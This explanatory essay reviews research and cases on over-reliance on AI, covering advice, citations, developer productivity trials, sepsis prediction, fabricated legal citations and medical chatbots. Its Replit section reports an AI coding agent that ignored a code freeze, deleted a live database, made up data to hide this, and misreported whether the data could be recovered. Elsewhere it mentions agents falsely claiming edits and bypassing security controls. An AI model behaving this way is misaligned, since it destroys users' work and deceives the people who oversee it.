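Having an AI answer available seems to make people less willing to leave a question unanswered. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could also see answers from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, which were almost always wrong because the researchers had chosen details that online text rarely describes.

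In one experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. In the other four experiments, participants who were not paid for accuracy declined 17% to 36% of the questions without AI and 1% to 6% with it. The drop was just as large when the AI's answer appeared automatically as when people had to ask for it.

Across all participants who were not paid for accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. So the AI must have replaced some answers that people would have got right, as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. One experiment also asked people to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Among those not paid for accuracy, the average was 30 without AI and 76 with it.

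The researchers picked questions that the AI would get wrong, so the experiments isolate people's willingness to answer when the available advice is bad. They don't measure whether AI helps or harms people overall, since fewer "I don't know" answers would have been an improvement if the AI had been right. When the researchers tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest question. Marcoccia and colleagues say it is untested whether an AI that is usually right would reduce "I don't know" answers as much.

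Three of the experiments also tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. These are the results of the third study, which reminded people of the payments at every question:

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
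| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Payment reduced how often people consulted the AI, from 5.3 questions out of six to 4.5. In all three experiments, it also raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. But they still declined far less often than people without AI, and this cost them money. On these figures, they lost about 6 cents per question, compared with half a cent for people without AI.

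These losses may come mainly from overconfidence rather than poor judgement about when to answer. When gains and losses are equal, answering is the better choice if the chance of being right is above 50%. In the experiment that measured confidence, people who had AI and were paid for accuracy reported an average confidence of 73.5 out of 100, but they were right only 17% of the time. If their ratings meant they thought they had a 73.5% chance of being right, they were correct to answer given that belief. The penalty would have had to be almost three times the reward for declining to be the better choice.

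### Warmth

Friendliness may also make a wrong answer more persuasive, though the evidence is weaker. In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model. The chatbot gave each person three right answers and three wrong ones. Some participants saw the answers in a neutral style, while others saw the same answers rewritten with emojis, the opening "Amazing question!" and an offer to explore the topic further. Everyone could also search the web.

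The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a wrong answer (p = 0.03). Someone who would have agreed with the neutral version half the time would agree with the warm one about two thirds of the time. Warmth had no significant effect on whether people checked answers elsewhere or on how many questions they got right.

Yazan and colleagues emphasise the effect on wrong answers, but the estimated effect on right answers was almost as large and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). More likely, warmth made people slightly more willing to agree with the chatbot in general, though even that is uncertain because the effect across all answers was not significant either (p = 0.077). The researchers chose at random which answers would be wrong, so the experiment can't show whether friendlier chatbots make more mistakes in ordinary use.

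Participants were influenced much more by how hard they thought a question was for the chatbot. When they thought a question was too difficult for it, they were less likely to accept its answer. This protected them from wrong answers, but it also led them to reject right ones.

### Citations

A citation in an AI answer may support the claim, lead to a page about something else, or refer to a source that doesn't exist. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US federal court penalised lawyers who had submitted court decisions that an AI system had invented.

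Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested whether citations make people trust an answer more, and whether it matters what the citations link to. In March 2024, they invited 303 people to ask ChatGPT any ten questions and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Average trust was 7.73 for answers without citations, 8.10 for answers with one and 8.17 for answers with five. The difference between one and five was not significant.

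Some participants unknowingly received random citations, which were irrelevant links found for other people's questions. In the statistical model, citations raised trust by 0.39 points and making them random lowered it by 0.27, so random citations seem to have added about 0.13 points compared with no citations. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations increase trust, but they don't report a direct test of this small difference. Their analysis also treats the 3,040 ratings as independent, although each person gave about ten, which makes the results look more certain than they are. The safer conclusion is that irrelevant citations are less convincing than relevant ones, and may be no more convincing than none.

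Participants rarely looked at where the links led. They moved their mouse over a citation, which displayed its address, for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations (about 10%). The researchers had found even the relevant links after ChatGPT answered, by searching the web for matching text, so ChatGPT had not based its answers on them.

Sources can still be a reasonable guide when people can use them to check a claim. In the experiment with Theta, Kim and colleagues found that clickable sources made people rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones. Their results may differ from Ding and colleagues' because Kim's team measured whether people used the answers, not how much people said they trusted them. The sources in their experiment also came from existing AI products, and nobody had replaced them with random links.

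Contradictions within an explanation were another useful cue in that experiment, as people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did so, so the evidence for a general conclusion is limited. But a contradiction does show that at least one statement is false, and a reader can notice it without knowing the subject. The final answer may still be right, though, and being consistent doesn't make an explanation correct.

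An AI system can also appeal to authority without giving a source, for example by referring to "research" or "experts". In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) searched for such language in 368,644 exchanges from real chatbot conversations. Their software detected it in 31.9% of answers, or about 21% after correcting for false alarms. Only 1.33% of answers contained a written-out web address, though some links may have been lost when the conversations were saved. Even so, many answers seem to mention evidence without giving the reader a way to find it.

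### Expressions of doubt

People trust an AI answer somewhat less when the system says it is unsure. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right half the time, and they could also use any other source. For one group, half of the AI's answers expressed doubt in the first person, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". This group agreed with the system less often, had less confidence in its answers and answered more questions correctly than people who saw AI answers without expressions of doubt. Impersonal wording, such as "There is uncertainty, but it seems...", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

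The researchers added the doubt at random, so it was no more common in wrong answers than in right ones. The doubt probably helped because the search engine was no better than chance, and people who distrusted it could look elsewhere. An exploratory analysis supports this, since the gain seemed to come from people accepting fewer wrong answers. If the search engine had been right 95% of the time, random doubt could have done harm by leading people to reject correct answers.

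Doubt is a reasonable guide to correctness only if a system expresses it more often when it is wrong. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found in *Relying on the Unreliable* that language models of the time systematically failed to express their uncertainty. Results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that this was partly a problem of wording, because the models' internal probabilities contained information that their usual explanations left out.

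Hedging appears to have little effect on what people say next in ordinary conversations. Biswas and Lin found that the odds of a user asking for evidence or confirmation, rather than carrying on, were only about 10% higher after a hedged answer than after an unhedged one. This is a correlation, and users may have checked answers elsewhere without mentioning it. Hedging may also be too common to stand out. In the same records, 62% of answers from xAI's chatbot Grok expressed some uncertainty, which makes it hard for readers to tell which answers most need checking.

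## Do regular users know how well AI is working for them?

Using AI every day may not correct people's mistaken beliefs about it, because nobody at work tells them how long a task would have taken without AI or which of its mistakes they missed. Daily users have still seen far more of AI's work than most participants in these experiments, so they might judge it better.

### Slower work that felt faster

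*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that compared programmers' beliefs about AI with its effect on their work. METR, a non-profit research institute, ran the trial in early 2025 with 16 developers, who supplied 246 real tasks from open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now long out of date.

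The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. But tasks took 19% longer when they could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). Economics experts had predicted a 39% saving, and machine learning experts 38%.

The developers didn't have to use AI on the tasks where the trial allowed it, so anyone who could tell when it was slowing them down could have avoided most of the lost time. Some may have kept using it because it made the work easier, but that wouldn't explain why they thought they were working faster.

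A single developer could hardly have noticed the slowdown, because nobody does the same task twice. Each developer did about 15 tasks, roughly half of them with AI. Suppose a developer's tasks take two hours on average, with a standard deviation of an hour and a half. With eight tasks done with AI and eight without, the two averages would typically differ by about 45 minutes by chance alone, while a 19% slowdown would add only 23 minutes. The researchers could detect the slowdown because they pooled everyone's tasks and adjusted for how difficult each one was.

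Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown, including the developers' overoptimism, their deep knowledge of their own projects and the AI's unreliability. In a blog post, the programmer Simon Willison suspected that the tools take a long time to learn. More than half of the participants had never used Cursor, and the one developer with more than 50 hours of experience with it did get faster, though one person's result can't settle the question. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, replied that earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience than these participants.

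People sometimes underestimate how much AI helps them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes an earlier trial of GitHub Copilot, an AI coding tool, in which programmers finished a small, self-contained task 56% faster but estimated their gain at about 35%. The true effects in the two trials were about 75 percentage points apart, but the users' estimates were only 15 points apart. The trials involved different people, tools and tasks, so the comparison is only suggestive, but it is consistent with people reporting a moderate gain regardless of the actual effect.

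### The trial that developers didn't want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools and a larger group of developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they consider its results unreliable. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. These are the estimates that METR (2026) gives for both trials:

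| Developers | Change in working time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The original 16, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of them who returned, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so they alone don't establish that AI saved any time. METR still thinks that it probably did, and that the true saving was larger than these figures, because the trial missed the work where AI helped most. In a survey, 30% to 50% of developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part at all, although METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably contributed.

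Suppose AI saves 5% of the time on seven of a developer's ten tasks and 60% on the other three, and all ten would take equally long without it. The average saving is 21.5%, but if the developer keeps the three tasks where AI helps most out of the trial, the trial will measure 5%. The confidence intervals don't account for this error, and collecting more tasks the same way wouldn't reduce it.

METR's argument relies on developers' expectations about where AI helps, and the first trial showed that such expectations can be much too high. But the bias arises whenever AI helps more on the tasks developers hold back than on the ones they submit, even if they misjudge how much time it saves.

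Some developers also left tasks unfinished if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Some ran an agent on one task while working on another, so they found it hard to say how long either had taken. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the benefit of AI has grown since early 2025.

METR's later study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), used company records and interviews instead of a trial to examine whether AI was speeding up the development of new models. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed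 the benchmarks. The 2025 slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects developers now, but the estimate covers a whole company and can't show whether individual employees know how much AI is helping them.

### What workers report in surveys

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers about how much they gained from AI (*Measuring the Self-Reported Impact of Early-2026 AI on Technical Worker Productivity*, 2026). The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. Respondents gave lower figures for how much more valuable their work had become, with medians of 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

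The difference makes sense because AI changes which tasks people choose to do. A researcher may use AI to build an interactive data display in an hour instead of a day, but they wouldn't have bothered to build it without AI. The researcher finished that task much faster, but the project gained little.

METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures. Its own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial, although they may also have overcorrected for it. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, so the sample may overrepresent AI enthusiasts.

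Respondents also estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when the first trial was under way and AI was slowing its participants down. The respondents' estimate may still have been right, because they were different people doing different work from the trial participants. Their answers to different questions were fairly consistent with each other, but people with mistaken beliefs can also give consistent answers.

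People may overestimate their gains partly because they judge by how much the AI produces. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* (2026) cites research linking programmers' sense of productivity to how many of the AI's suggestions they accept. Accepting a suggestion is easy to notice, while the time spent correcting it later is spread over other work. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) surveyed coding-agent users and found that those who mentioned a drawback did not rate their overall productivity lower than other respondents did.

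AI use can also create work for colleagues. In the same survey, 55% of the 299 people who answered the question said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, which took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found a similar problem in records of 300 million work events from 718 firms. Programmers produced more code after their firms adopted AI agents, but colleagues took longer to review it, commented more and asked for revisions more often. The firms' software output therefore rose less than their programmers' productivity. A programmer who counts only their own hours could be right about the time they saved and still overestimate how much AI helps the firm.

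Users notice some of the drawbacks of relying on AI. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a simple web game. Some used an agent that edited their code, and others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users did better on this task but scored much lower on questions about how their own code worked. They also had little advantage when they later had to extend the code without the agent. They said they understood their code less well, but still preferred the agent because it was quick and easy to use. That preference may be reasonable for a throwaway game, but people who don't understand their code are less likely to notice errors in it.

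### Failures that people forget or never see

People who judge an AI system from experience also have to remember how it failed. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent carries out a task in a way its user didn't expect or want. They collected 163,487 posts from Reddit communities about AI and used a language model to find 4,367 that described such failures. They sorted these into 23 categories, such as ignoring an instruction, continuing to run without making progress, and claiming to have changed a file the agent never touched.

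The researchers then asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to describe a time when an agent had let them down. Only 36 described a specific delegation failure, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 categories. Each participant then read short scenarios illustrating five of the categories and said whether they had experienced anything similar. With this help, every category was recognised by at least one participant.

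How often people recalled a category of failure unaided did not correlate with how often they recognised it in a scenario (rho = −0.06, where 1 means the two rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated). For example, 81% of the people who read about agents flattering or apologising too much said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it unaided. How often a category appeared on Reddit was also unrelated to how often participants recognised it, so the failures people post about most are not necessarily the most common.

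These numbers are imprecise because only 14 to 17 people rated each category. The 81% is 13 people out of 16, which is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 93%. With only 23 categories to compare, the data are also compatible with a moderate positive correlation, up to about 0.36. The researchers asked each person for only one failure, and people probably chose a memorable one over a common one. Few people would think of flattery first when asked how an agent had failed at a task, even if it annoyed them. Reading a scenario may also have persuaded some people that something similar had happened to them. The study does show that asking people to recall a failure is a poor way to find out which failures they have experienced.

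Participants also rated the more serious failures as harder to notice (rho = −0.61). They considered it especially serious when an agent bypassed a security control or exposed private information. Few said this had happened to them; 5 of 17 reported a bypassed control and 1 of 14 reported exposed information. These failures may be rare, but users can only report the ones they discover. Across all 23 categories, more people reported experiencing the failures that participants rated easier to notice.

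Suppose an agent makes ten obvious errors and ten hidden ones in 100 tasks, and its user notices nine of the obvious errors and one of the hidden ones. The user would conclude that the agent is right 90% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. They would also think that nearly all its errors are obvious. More experience of the same kind would make them more confident in both false beliefs.

People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious than others did, and were more willing to keep using agents. They may have learned that the failure is easy to fix, like one participant who discarded an agent's unwanted changes and redid the work. But they may also have experienced only the milder cases, or the ones they caught in time. Ratings of how easy a failure would be to notice can't show which explanation is right, because the study didn't test whether anyone could detect one.

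### Why people stop checking

Users often discover errors long after they have accepted the work. In the study by Mittal and colleagues, an agent reported to one Reddit user that it had updated all 15 files, but the user later discovered that it had left one unchanged. A security flaw may cause no trouble until someone exploits it. *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering* cites an earlier study in which people with AI assistance wrote less secure code but felt more confident in it.

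Checking an AI's answers helps users find errors sooner, and users who check less see fewer of them. Suppose an assistant is wrong 5% of the time, and its user checks one answer in ten thoroughly enough to catch any mistake. The user will find about one error for every 200 answers they receive, and has a 61% chance of finding none in 100. If they forget how few answers they checked, they will think the assistant is much more reliable than it is.

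Checking less as a system improves can still be sensible. In the airline example, a clerk's review cost 0.2 per answer and caught nine errors in ten. If an error costs 9 and the system is wrong 10% of the time, each review prevents an average loss of 0.81. If the system is wrong only 1% of the time, a review prevents an average loss of 0.08, which is less than it costs. But if the user then gives the system a harder kind of task, the error rate may go up, and a user who has stopped checking has no way to see that.

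People also become less attentive without making any such calculation. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, draw on decades of research on complacency, the tendency to monitor automation less closely when it usually works. They describe "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also report that experienced developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its tests. This is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, but the evidence for these shortcuts comes from a study of people using coding agents.

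How much people check seems to depend on the work. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people looked at where a citation led only about 10% of the time. The developers in METR's first trial were much more careful. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, according to the researchers' table of likely causes, which Willison reproduces. They knew their projects well, had to meet strict standards, and had other programmers reviewing the results. In the web game experiment, where nothing was at stake after the session, some students accepted the agent's edits automatically, and those students tended to understand their code less well.

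People don't always check more after noticing a failure. Mittal and colleagues asked participants what they would change after each failure, and they most often said they would give the agent better instructions (36% of the changes proposed by people who had experienced the failure). People were more likely to propose checking the work themselves when the agent had misreported what it did or had only appeared to succeed. That's reasonable, because better instructions don't help much if the agent's report can't be trusted.

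### Has the model got worse?

Users often complain that an AI model has gotten worse since they started using it. Some of these complaints would arise even if the model had not changed. Suppose a model fails on 10% of tasks at random, and someone gives it 20 tasks a week. They will see two failures in an average week, but five or more in about 4% of weeks. Among a million such users, around 43,000 would see five or more failures in any given week, and they could easily find each other online. People also tend to give a model harder work as they get used to it, which makes it fail more often.

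Users who think a model's answers have got worse are sometimes right. In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025), Anthropic confirmed that three faults in the systems running Claude had made its answers worse in August and early September. One fault sent some requests to the wrong kind of server, affecting 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour. Around 30% of people using the coding agent Claude Code during that period had at least one message misdirected.

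Anthropic's tests had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. At first, the company couldn't tell the complaints apart from the usual variation in feedback. It denied ever lowering quality to cope with demand. Users had detected a real decline before Anthropic's benchmarks did, although they couldn't tell what had caused it. The faults affected some users more than others, so a user who saw no change could have been right about their own experience.

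In 2023, many users said GPT-4 had become less capable, and *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) seemed to confirm this. It reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June. But Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out that all the numbers in the test were prime. When they tried numbers that weren't, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "not prime". Neither version could do the task, so the result showed a change in the model's behaviour rather than a loss of ability. Such a change can still spoil a prompt that someone has relied on for months, and to that person the model would seem to have got worse.

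## Why are AI systems given work they cannot do dependably?

Hospitals, law firms and software companies could test an AI system before they depend on it, but many assume that it works. Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* that critics of AI often make the same assumption. For example, auditors of AI hiring tools check whether a tool selects enough people from each protected group, but rarely whether its scores predict anything about job performance. Raji and colleagues write that a product that doesn't work has no benefits to weigh against its harms and shouldn't be on the market.

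They examined 283 reported failures from 2012 to 2021 and sorted the causes into four groups:

- Some tasks are impossible. No system can tell from a photograph whether someone is a criminal, because faces don't contain that information.
- Engineers make mistakes in design, testing or safety features. Idaho set disability benefits with a formula based on records so faulty that its developers had to throw out two thirds of them.
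- Some systems fail after deployment, when they meet conditions their developers didn't plan for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photos in almost half of one year's facial recognition searches.
- Sellers overstate what a product can do. The startup ScaleFactor advertised AI that could replace accountants, but dozens of human accountants did most of the work.

These cases come from a list of AI controversies, so they can't show what share of AI systems fail. The paper also predates ChatGPT, and language models now do many things that no product could do in 2022. But it is harder to check whether a general-purpose system works, because its seller doesn't have to specify what it is for.

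### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and patients are more likely to survive if treatment starts early. In 2018 Epic Systems released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use Epic's records software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

They had some evidence that it worked. Epic had developed and tested the model on 405,000 patient encounters, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company reported that the model scored 76% to 83% at telling patients with sepsis from those without, where guessing would score 50%.

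*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Given one stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%). It also raised alerts for 18% of all patients, and only about one in eight of them had sepsis.

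Much of the gap came from how Epic had defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that the company identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. An alert that comes after the doctor has ordered antibiotics can improve the model's score but doesn't help the patient. The Michigan researchers excluded these late alerts. One of them, Karandeep Singh, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis from the one that matters to patients.

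A hospital could have discovered this by running the model with its scores hidden from staff and comparing those scores with later diagnoses. Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, did this with the model's second version before deciding whether to use it. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that discrimination over 198,494 visits ranged from 85% to 94% across three standard definitions of sepsis. Under the definition Epic had used to train this version, discrimination dropped to 75% when they counted only predictions made before a lactate test was first ordered, which is often a sign that a clinician already suspects sepsis.

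Epic released the second version of its sepsis model in 2022, and hospitals can train it on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions across 227,091 encounters in four US health systems. Discrimination was 82% to 92% for the new version and 65% to 84% for the old one. The old version did about as well in one system as Epic had first reported but much worse in another, so a test at one hospital is a poor guide to performance elsewhere.

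The new version still raises many false alarms. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. The score needed to catch that many cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many cases or overwhelm its staff with alerts. In August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version, while more than 100 still used the original.

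The way researchers count alerts can also make the same model look better or worse. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), the second version had 86% discrimination when the researchers used one score per hospital stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they used the highest score from the eight hours before it began, which left out any earlier false alarms. When they instead checked at every hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours, discrimination fell to 62%, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one rather than six. The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences. However, Tuttle and colleagues hadn't trained the model on their own hospitals' records, and Wong, Currey and colleagues found a smaller drop in hospitals that had trained it on theirs.

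### Invented cases in court

Lawyers who cite an invented case have often relied only on an AI answer that gave it a plausible name and reference. Legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering also make errors. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found false or unsupported material in 17% to 33% of these tools' answers.

The researcher Damien Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists legal decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They're Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

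The number of new cases may now be falling. Charlotin counted 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and thinks the total is small, all things considered. Delays in finding cases may explain part of the decline. The 2026 cases and the 690 already in the database in mid-December add up to 2,080, which leaves 254 others. Charlotin probably found many of those some time after the decisions, so the counts for the latest quarters may also grow. The database can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many court filings use AI or how many invented citations go unnoticed.

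An invented citation was part of the reasoning behind a decision to keep prosecuting a child. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) describes the English High Court's judgment of 29 October 2026. A senior prosecutor's written record of the decision referred three times to a Court of Appeal case that doesn't exist. Her superior confirmed the decision six days later, and the child's lawyers found the error only after receiving the record in October. The judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error made no difference to the outcome. The Guardian reported that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search; this detail doesn't come from the judgment. Rose's *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court* (2026) notes that the prosecution service had made this kind of mistake before.

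Looking up the case in a law library's database would have caught the error in minutes, and that check is almost always worth making. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* reports that a New York federal judge ordered a lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered his false citations. If looking up a citation costs $10 and an invented one costs $39,000 when noticed, the check pays for itself if the chance of being caught with an invented citation is more than 1 in 3,900.

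Warnings alone haven't stopped people from giving AI systems work they cannot do dependably. Willison (2025), writing about the database, recalls that he had "naively" expected the publicity around the first well-known case, two years earlier, to stop other lawyers from making the same mistake.

### Medical advice that didn't reach the patient

Language models can pass medical exams, so it is natural to think they could advise the public. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in a randomised trial with 1,298 people in the UK.

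Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about people who fall ill at home and agreed on the right response to each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant medical conditions. The researchers then assigned each participant to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, any source they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or a trusted website, such as the National Health Service's. The trial collected 600 responses from each group.

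| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right response |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they chose the right response.

Some information was lost in both directions between participants and models. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out details the model needed. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, well below the 95% they reached when given the full scenario. Even when a model mentioned a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answers. They had trouble picking out the good suggestions, since 34% of the conditions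 the models mentioned were relevant, compared with only 39% of those participants listed.

The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One was told to lie down in a dark room, and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care.

The gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates how much better the models did alone. Bean and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it included at least one relevant condition and did not penalize wrong ones, so listing more conditions improved the chance of being marked correct. Participants listed only 1.33 on average. Choosing the right response is a fairer comparison because everyone had to pick one of five options, and the gap there was much smaller. Even without a user involved, the models chose correctly only 56% of the time, which is far from dependable.

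A trial with real users would have revealed the problem before a public launch. The researchers also had a language model play the patient, but the simulated patients did better than real people, and their results did not reliably predict which scenarios real people would find difficult. The trial ran from August to October 2024, so its figures don't apply to current models. Newer models may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues say it's unclear whether higher scores on medical tests will lead to better results for users.

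In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar gap outside medicine. They took 396 questions from a widely used benchmark and had people work through them in 7,336 conversations, each with one of two language models. The models' accuracy when working alone did not predict how accurate people were when using them, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. After the researchers trained a user simulator on some of the real conversations, its estimates for new questions correlated much better with people's results. Bean and colleagues' simulation may have done so poorly because they only instructed a model to act like a patient.

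### An agent that ignored a code freeze

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent should make no changes, but it deleted his live database. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), it also made up data that hid the mistake.

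Lemkin had treated an instruction in ordinary words as if it could block the agent's actions. The Stack reports that he asked afterwards how anyone could use the tool for live work "if it ignores all orders and deletes your database". An agent may follow such an instruction many times and still break it once, so its earlier compliance would have been weak evidence that the database was safe.

The agent then told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database to an earlier state. This was also wrong. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data, but he might have lost it for good if he had believed the agent. The agent's later statement that it had "panicked" is also unreliable evidence of why it acted, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation without any record of what caused its actions.

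Testing the agent on a copy of the database might have revealed the problem, but only if the agent had happened to break the freeze during the test. A more dependable safeguard is to deny the agent access to live data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, and the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, according to Tom's Hardware. It also added a mode that lets users plan changes with the agent without it making any. These measures limit the damage when the agent doesn't follow instructions, but they don't make it more likely to follow them.

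### Who gains when people overstate reliability

Sellers can make money from a claim long before anyone tests it. In 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union ran Amazon's facial recognition software at its default setting, and it wrongly matched 28 members of the US Congress to police mugshots. Amazon replied that police should require 95% or 99% confidence for a match, but Raji and colleagues point out that the company had marketed the product with thresholds of 80% or 85%. The cancer hospital MD Anderson cancelled its contracts for IBM's Watson system after spending $62 million without results.

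Buyers often know less about the product than the seller does, and they may have reasons not to test it thoroughly. US health authorities judge hospitals partly on their sepsis rates, so a hospital has a reason to adopt a sepsis model quickly, especially one that comes with its existing records software. A silent trial, in which the model runs without clinicians seeing its output, takes time, and a bad result would leave the hospital without a model it could use.

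Managers and politicians may see adopting AI as a sign of progress and find it embarrassing to admit that it has failed. Raji and colleagues describe how Indiana's governor persisted with a $1.4 billion project to automate welfare decisions, although denials of applications rose by 54%. Junior staff may feel unable to object. In Idaho, the people who heard appeals against the faulty benefits formula thought they had no authority to question its results.

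The person who chooses the system also rarely bears all the harm its errors cause. Suppose an error does nine times as much harm as a success does good, so the system must succeed at least 90% of the time to avoid doing more harm than good. If two thirds of that harm falls on patients or benefit claimants, the buyer sees an error as only three times as bad as a success is good, and will accept a success rate of 75%. A well-informed, rational buyer could therefore choose a system that does more harm than good overall.

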